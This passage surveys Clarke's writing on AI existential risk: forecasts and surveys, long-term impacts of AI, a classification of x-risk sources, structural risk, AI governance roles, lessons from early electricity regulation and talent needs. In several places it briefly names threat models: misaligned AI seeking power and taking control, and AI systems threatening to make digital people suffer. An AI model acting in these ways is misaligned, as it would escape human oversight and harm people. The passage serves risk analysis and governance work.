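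Few respondents deferred to surveys of AI researchers. Clarke approved, because forecasting isn't those researchers' job and many of them seemed to give inconsistent answers. In one such survey, which Clarke had quoted elsewhere, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, but gave the same chance of all jobs being automated only within 120 years.

### Later surveys and shorter timelines

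AI researchers in general have given lower estimates of the risk than the specialists did in 2020. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the event, which was held at Harvard, the audience gave a median of around 50% on a similar question with slightly different wording. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical, however.

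*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, which Clarke had considered too late to use. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. These probabilities are not conditional, but they cover events far less severe than existential catastrophe, since losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. The categories still overlapped. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

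Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive still differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI that could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and expected it around 2050 if so. The experts' short-term forecasts already looked cautious. On a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR, they expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

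Kokotajlo, one of the people forum users deferred to most in 2022, expects AI much sooner. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, all of them, including Kokotajlo, thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

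Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

Christiano, another of those named in 2022, has also become more worried about the near future. In September, Chivers (2026) quoted him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

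Clarke's warning about double counting applies to the new forecasts too. Six people signed the November update, but the METR estimate influenced them more than any other evidence, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasters. Several of their extrapolations also rely on companies' or employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. But they explained how they reached their numbers, as Clarke had asked people to do.

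## Other long-term risks and the work of AI governance

### Five ways AI could change the far future

Clarke also wrote about dangers other than losing control of AI. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone looked for effects, good or bad, that would last for many generations, or roughly a hundred years or more. They expected AI to have such effects because it is a general purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. People will probably use it almost everywhere, keep improving it and build other inventions on it.

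They searched papers on AI and society for effects that could change the chance of a global catastrophe, change the chance of human extinction, lock in some important feature of the world for a very long time, or permanently alter the world's course in another way, such as by ending all disease. They then grouped the effects into five areas and researched each one further.

| Area | How AI might help | How AI might harm | Clarke and Whittlestone's verdict |
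|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Better energy storage, slower ageing | Easier ways to make pathogens and weapons | Very unclear |
| Cooperation and conflict | Translation, more credible agreements | Military systems that escalate by mistake | More likely to be negative on current trends |
| Power and inequality | Growth that reduces poverty | Monopolies, falling wages, permanent dictatorship | More extreme concentration of power is a real possibility |
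| Knowledge and problem solving | Early warning of epidemics, tools for reasoning | Mass persuasion, loss of trust in all sources | More reason for worry than for optimism |
| Values | Less pressure to compete, more deliberate choices | Loss of control to misaligned systems | Could go either way |

The verdicts lean towards pessimism, but this may partly reflect what other researchers chose to study. Clarke and Whittlestone had particular trouble finding work on how AI could bring about lasting reductions in inequality, and noted that few people had explored in depth how it could help cooperation. They called for more research on AI's benefits.

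In science, the benefits and dangers of AI are closely connected. AI could make scientists more productive, free other workers to become scientists, or raise economic growth and so research funding. It could also do the research itself, which Clarke and Whittlestone expected to have the most dramatic effects. If software can generate ideas and run experiments, people can run many copies of it day and night. Some problems that human scientists had been unable to solve would also become manageable. For years, biologists made little progress in predicting how proteins fold because there were too many possibilities to test, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough.

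Faster discovery does not necessarily change the far future. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have soon afterwards. Timing matters more when a discovery comes early enough to prevent a disaster, such as a vaccine before a pandemic, or when a dangerous technology comes before any defence against it. Progress in biology could help people live longer, but it could also let people with little expertise make dangerous pathogens. A more speculative worry was atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom, which could make weapons much easier to produce on a large scale.

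Clarke and Whittlestone argued that faster science would also worsen the *pacing problem*, the tendency of governance to fall behind technology. Developers know more about a new technology than regulators do, and companies can pay more than governments for the best people. Lobbying slows new rules. Governments also face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape early, when its effects are hardest to predict. Faster discovery worsens this dilemma by giving governments less time to learn about one technology before the next arrives.

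Clarke and Whittlestone left open how capable AI would have to be to automate research in each field. The answer matters a great deal for their argument because automating research in dangerous fields before protective ones would be much worse than the reverse.

### Sorting the risks

Three weeks after sharing this paper on the EA Forum, Clarke rearranged many of its dangers in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a short post that Clarke called a quick attempt. It has four groups:

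- Misaligned AI that seeks power, as in the takeover scenarios.
- Other sources of existential risk that AI makes worse. AI could help someone create a pathogen that kills everyone, make full-scale nuclear war more likely, or trap humanity in a dystopia.
- Risk factors that AI makes worse. These would not end humanity's prospects themselves but would make other disasters harder to avoid. Clarke listed conflict and damage to the ways people find out what is true.
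- Conflict between powerful AI systems. If it is possible to create digital people (simulated people who might be conscious), one system might threaten to make them suffer in order to get its way.

Clarke described three kinds of dystopia. One is "stable totalitarianism", in which a small group uses AI to rule everyone else for a very long time. Another is a "lame" future, in which people lock in mediocre values or institutions because they did not think hard enough before choosing.

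The third, less familiar kind is "value erosion", in which competition pushes people to give up things they value. People already give up time with family, or spend money on weapons instead of schools, to keep up with their rivals. But biological people need some minimum of wellbeing to go on competing, which limits how bad this can get. Clarke and Whittlestone pointed out that digital people might have no such minimum, and could come under pressure to edit their own preferences until they cared only about output. Competition could then lead to a much worse world without being any stronger than before.

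One reader suggested moving dangerous technologies to the risk factors, since AI would make an existing danger worse. Clarke agreed with most of the reader's other suggestions but had meant the dangerous technologies category to cover only those that directly cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On this scheme, a nuclear war that ends civilisation is a source of existential risk, while a smaller war that destroys trust between countries is a risk factor. Clarke admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. It is also hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows how far a war will go.

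The classification is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't include estimates of likelihood, so it can't settle which risks deserve the most attention. *A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023) recommended it to newcomers as an overview of the threats.

### Harm without misuse or accident

Discussions of AI risk often distinguish accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, from misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in Lawfare that this division misses a great deal, and proposed also looking at the structure around a technology. Fossil fuels, for example, changed the climate even though they worked as intended and nobody burned them for that purpose.

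In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Clarke and Whittlestone treated structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. To prevent avalanches, for example, one could try to stop every careless hiker, but it may be more effective to look at how steep the trails are. For AI, the slope corresponds to the incentives that push even competent and well-meaning people towards harmful choices.

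Most real cases have mixed causes. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' vehicles. Clarke and Whittlestone saw some incompetence here as well as a bad incentive. A reader objected to calling this an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised the car would be less safe.

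Other cases involve neither malice nor incompetence. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to have enough weapons left to retaliate after an attack. If AI gets better at processing surveillance data, states may be able to find launch sites that used to be hidden. Neither side can then be sure it could retaliate, so nuclear war becomes more likely, even if every AI system works correctly and governments only want to protect themselves. Less dramatically, AI could lead to more monopolies by making very large companies easier to coordinate.

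If any risk can have structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher Krueger recommended their post as a good primer but did not follow this suggestion, writing that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

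Clarke later lost some enthusiasm for the term "structural risk". Replying to the reader who had objected to the Uber example, Clarke wrote that the term mostly added a confusing abstraction, and that it mattered more to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all three together. A commenter preferred the legal scale, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident. That scale is better for deciding how much to blame the Uber engineers, but it describes what people knew or should have known and leaves out the pressure they were under. Other researchers have kept the term. Kilian (2024) proposed using scenarios and simulations to study structural risks, including how AI might shift power and weaken people's control over decisions.

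### Who worked on AI governance

On the day the structural risk post appeared, Clarke also published an overview of longtermist AI governance, the part of the field motivated by concern for the far future. It is the most popular of Clarke's forum posts. Clarke arranged the work along a spectrum from the most foundational to the most practical:

- Strategy research looks for high-level goals. For instance, if AI is likely to improve in sudden jumps, only a few developers may matter, and governance should concentrate on influencing them.
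- Tactics research looks for plans that would achieve those goals. One such plan is the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing the benefits of AI widely, which might also give companies less reason to race.
- Policy development turns a plan into a precise request to a government or company, because a small loophole can make a regulation useless.
- Advocacy and implementation get the policy adopted and carry it out.

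Ideas also travel the other way, since there is little point in researching a policy that no government would accept. Clarke listed field-building separately from the spectrum because it supports all of these activities. It could mean recruiting more people with the same aims, or building close ties with policymakers, social scientists and machine learning researchers.

Clarke thought policy work should mostly build general capacity, such as governments' ability to monitor AI development, because it was so unclear how AI would turn out. Clarke also thought specific proposals were worth pushing when they were obviously good, for example keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

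Clarke guessed that only around 60 people in AI governance were motivated by very long-term effects. The overview also named organisations doing each kind of work, and a reader objected that many of their staff did not share this motive. The reader said that very few did at two of the think tanks, and that even at DeepMind and OpenAI, only a minority of those working on these issues did. Clarke accepted the point. The list therefore makes the longtermist field look larger than it is, but the estimate of 60 is unaffected because it counted people by motive.

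Later estimates count people by the work they do. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 500 full-time people worked on non-technical AI safety, which includes governance, policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 had been 100. He looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the people in technical safety. He could be missing a similar share of the people in governance.

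Part of the growth came from governments. The British, American and European public bodies in McAleese's list account for 85 of the 500, and none of those bodies existed when Clarke wrote the overview. AI companies seem to have been slower to hire. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

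### Lessons from electricity

AI governance had few people and little experience to draw on, so historical precedents were a natural place to look. For *The ‘Old AI’*, Clarke and Cooke (2022) spent about two weeks studying the early regulation of electricity, mainly in the United States and Britain. Neither had a background in history, and Clarke thought the post more likely than not to contain an important error. They wrote it in April 2022 and released it as a draft that December because otherwise they would never have published it.

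Several of their eight lessons are about accidents. In New York, a lineman was electrocuted in a tangle of overhead wires above a lunchtime crowd that included influential city politicians. The public outcry helped produce one of the first government regulations on electricity, which made companies bury high-voltage lines. Most of the city's electrical network was switched off for a short time in 1889 and 1890 for the work, and New Yorkers celebrated the New Year largely by candlelight and gaslight.

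But others exploited the same accidents. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, argued for a ban on his competitors' alternating current. Neither type was inherently more dangerous. The sensible response was to bury high-voltage lines of both kinds, but Edison opposed this. Gas companies also encouraged the panic, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths than electric ones.

Clarke and Cooke expected the first serious AI accidents to create similar opportunities for regulation and similar attempts to exploit them. A government might restrict the company or type of product involved without addressing the underlying cause. They therefore recommended preparing proposals before an accident happens.

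Unexpected groups, such as insurers, could also help. In 1881, New York's fire insurers published one of the earliest sets of rules for electrical installation, which became the basis of many later state and federal codes. Insurers charged less for buildings that met their standards. Technical experts also had a lot of influence, especially before the rules were settled, which suggested that AI experts should get involved early.

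Britain's electricity grid was Clarke and Cooke's main evidence that government intervention need not hold back innovation. Private suppliers had not built a national grid, so in 1926 Britain began to put transmission under public control. It set up a public corporation to build the grid, and nine years later the country had caught up with the best American practice. By 1990 public ownership had become inefficient, and the government privatised the industry. Clarke and Cooke took this as a reason to keep adapting rules as a technology matures. The grid is weaker evidence about safety rules, however, because it was meant to make electricity cheaper and more reliable.

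They also noted that homes already have electricity meters, and fuse boxes that limit how much current people can draw. This precedent might make it easier to argue for monitoring the computing power that developers use to train AI.

The comparison with electricity has limits. Clarke and Cooke expected AI to spread faster than electricity did, because a trained model is cheap to run and AI can help develop better AI. Electrical accidents were also local, so New York could learn from a death and bury the wires, whereas a misaligned AI system that has taken control may leave no one able to make new rules.

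An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia drew a different lesson from the same history. It pointed out that industrial countries never regulated electricity comprehensively as a technology, and argued against doing so for AI. Most of Clarke and Cooke's own examples fit this view, since they concern wires, buildings and power companies. This is hard to reconcile with their worry that the European Union's AI Act would regulate AI by its uses. That worry makes sense only if some of the danger lies in the models themselves, which has no precedent in electricity.

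Shackell (2025) compared the AI boom with the electricity boom of the 1920s and was more pessimistic about the timing of regulation. The United States broke up its huge electricity holding companies only in 1935, after the stock market crash made previously unthinkable reforms possible. On this account, a financial disaster can lead to regulation, just as a safety accident can, but the resulting rules may deal mainly with the financial problem.

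### Scarce skills

At GovAI, Clarke interviewed a small number of people who hired for research organisations, think tanks and AI companies for *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), and talked to two more people about technical work. Every team wanted people who could develop policy. Chances to influence policy had become more frequent, but few people could both judge whether a policy would do good overall and work out exactly what officials or companies should do to carry it out.

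In the companion post, *Aptitudes for AI governance work* (2023), Clarke gave an example of the judgement involved. If the US government stopped large technology companies from buying AI startups, AI progress might speed up or slow down, depending on whether researchers have more new ideas when spread across many small firms. The policy might also weaken America's lead over China, or make safety rules easier to pass. A good policy researcher has to notice such questions, decide which ones matter most and ignore the rest.

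There was also a shortage of technical experts who could handle vague questions, such as how good decentralised AI training will get. An organisation can hire an outside engineer to answer a precise question, but part of this work is deciding what to ask. Clarke heard that junior researchers tended to know too few concrete facts about law, policymaking and AI, and to spend too long learning which organisation was working on what. Weak writing also held some of them back, though Clarke thought writing was easier to improve than reasoning.

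The evidence for these findings is thin. Clarke had spent only about five hours talking to people about hiring, and described the findings on junior researchers as anecdotal. Clarke was also less confident about the aptitudes for practical work than about those for research. The aptitudes post refers to eight aptitudes but lists seven. A reader asked which countries the findings applied to, because someone well qualified for policy work in Britain might be poorly qualified for it in India.

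Later evidence mostly supports the findings on technical skills. *Position* (2024) describes a shortage of technical talent in governance institutions and notes that some regulations depend on technical solutions that don't exist yet. In April 2026, a forum user reviewed the evidence on hiring and found signs of high demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. But they found little recent public information, and still considered Clarke's post by far the most comprehensive source on governance jobs.

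Asking employers also reveals only the jobs they already know they want to fill. Clarke wrote in the notes on field-building that some of the most important future jobs might never be advertised, such as leading a policy team that exists only because someone proposed it. Clarke therefore wanted more people to prepare to be founders, meaning people who start and lead new teams, including teams inside governments and AI companies. Founders would need to be good at strategy, management and their team's work, and able to win over colleagues.

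Clarke also wanted people to prepare for "crunch time", the dangerous period around the arrival of very advanced AI. Because senior people would be too busy to consult then, Clarke thought others should form their own views in advance and practise giving quick advice to decision-makers, making decisions under pressure and thinking through worst cases. Clarke also wondered whether people should specialise less, but was unsure because specialists are usually valuable.

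This advice depends on a guess about what crunch time will be like, and Clarke gave no evidence that practice beforehand would help. But important teams can appear within a year or two, as the new government bodies did, which is a reason to prepare people to lead them.

Ryan Kidd, who works at the training programme MATS, made a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He argued that the field gives researchers and prolific writers too much status compared with founders, and acknowledged a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself. In a comment on the post, one reader agreed that many more people should start organisations but found the arguments weak. The reader suggested that the field's central examples of founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, all of which build advanced AI. Clarke had wanted the new teams to have "thoughtful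 and risk-conscious" people, but the notes give no way to identify them in advance.
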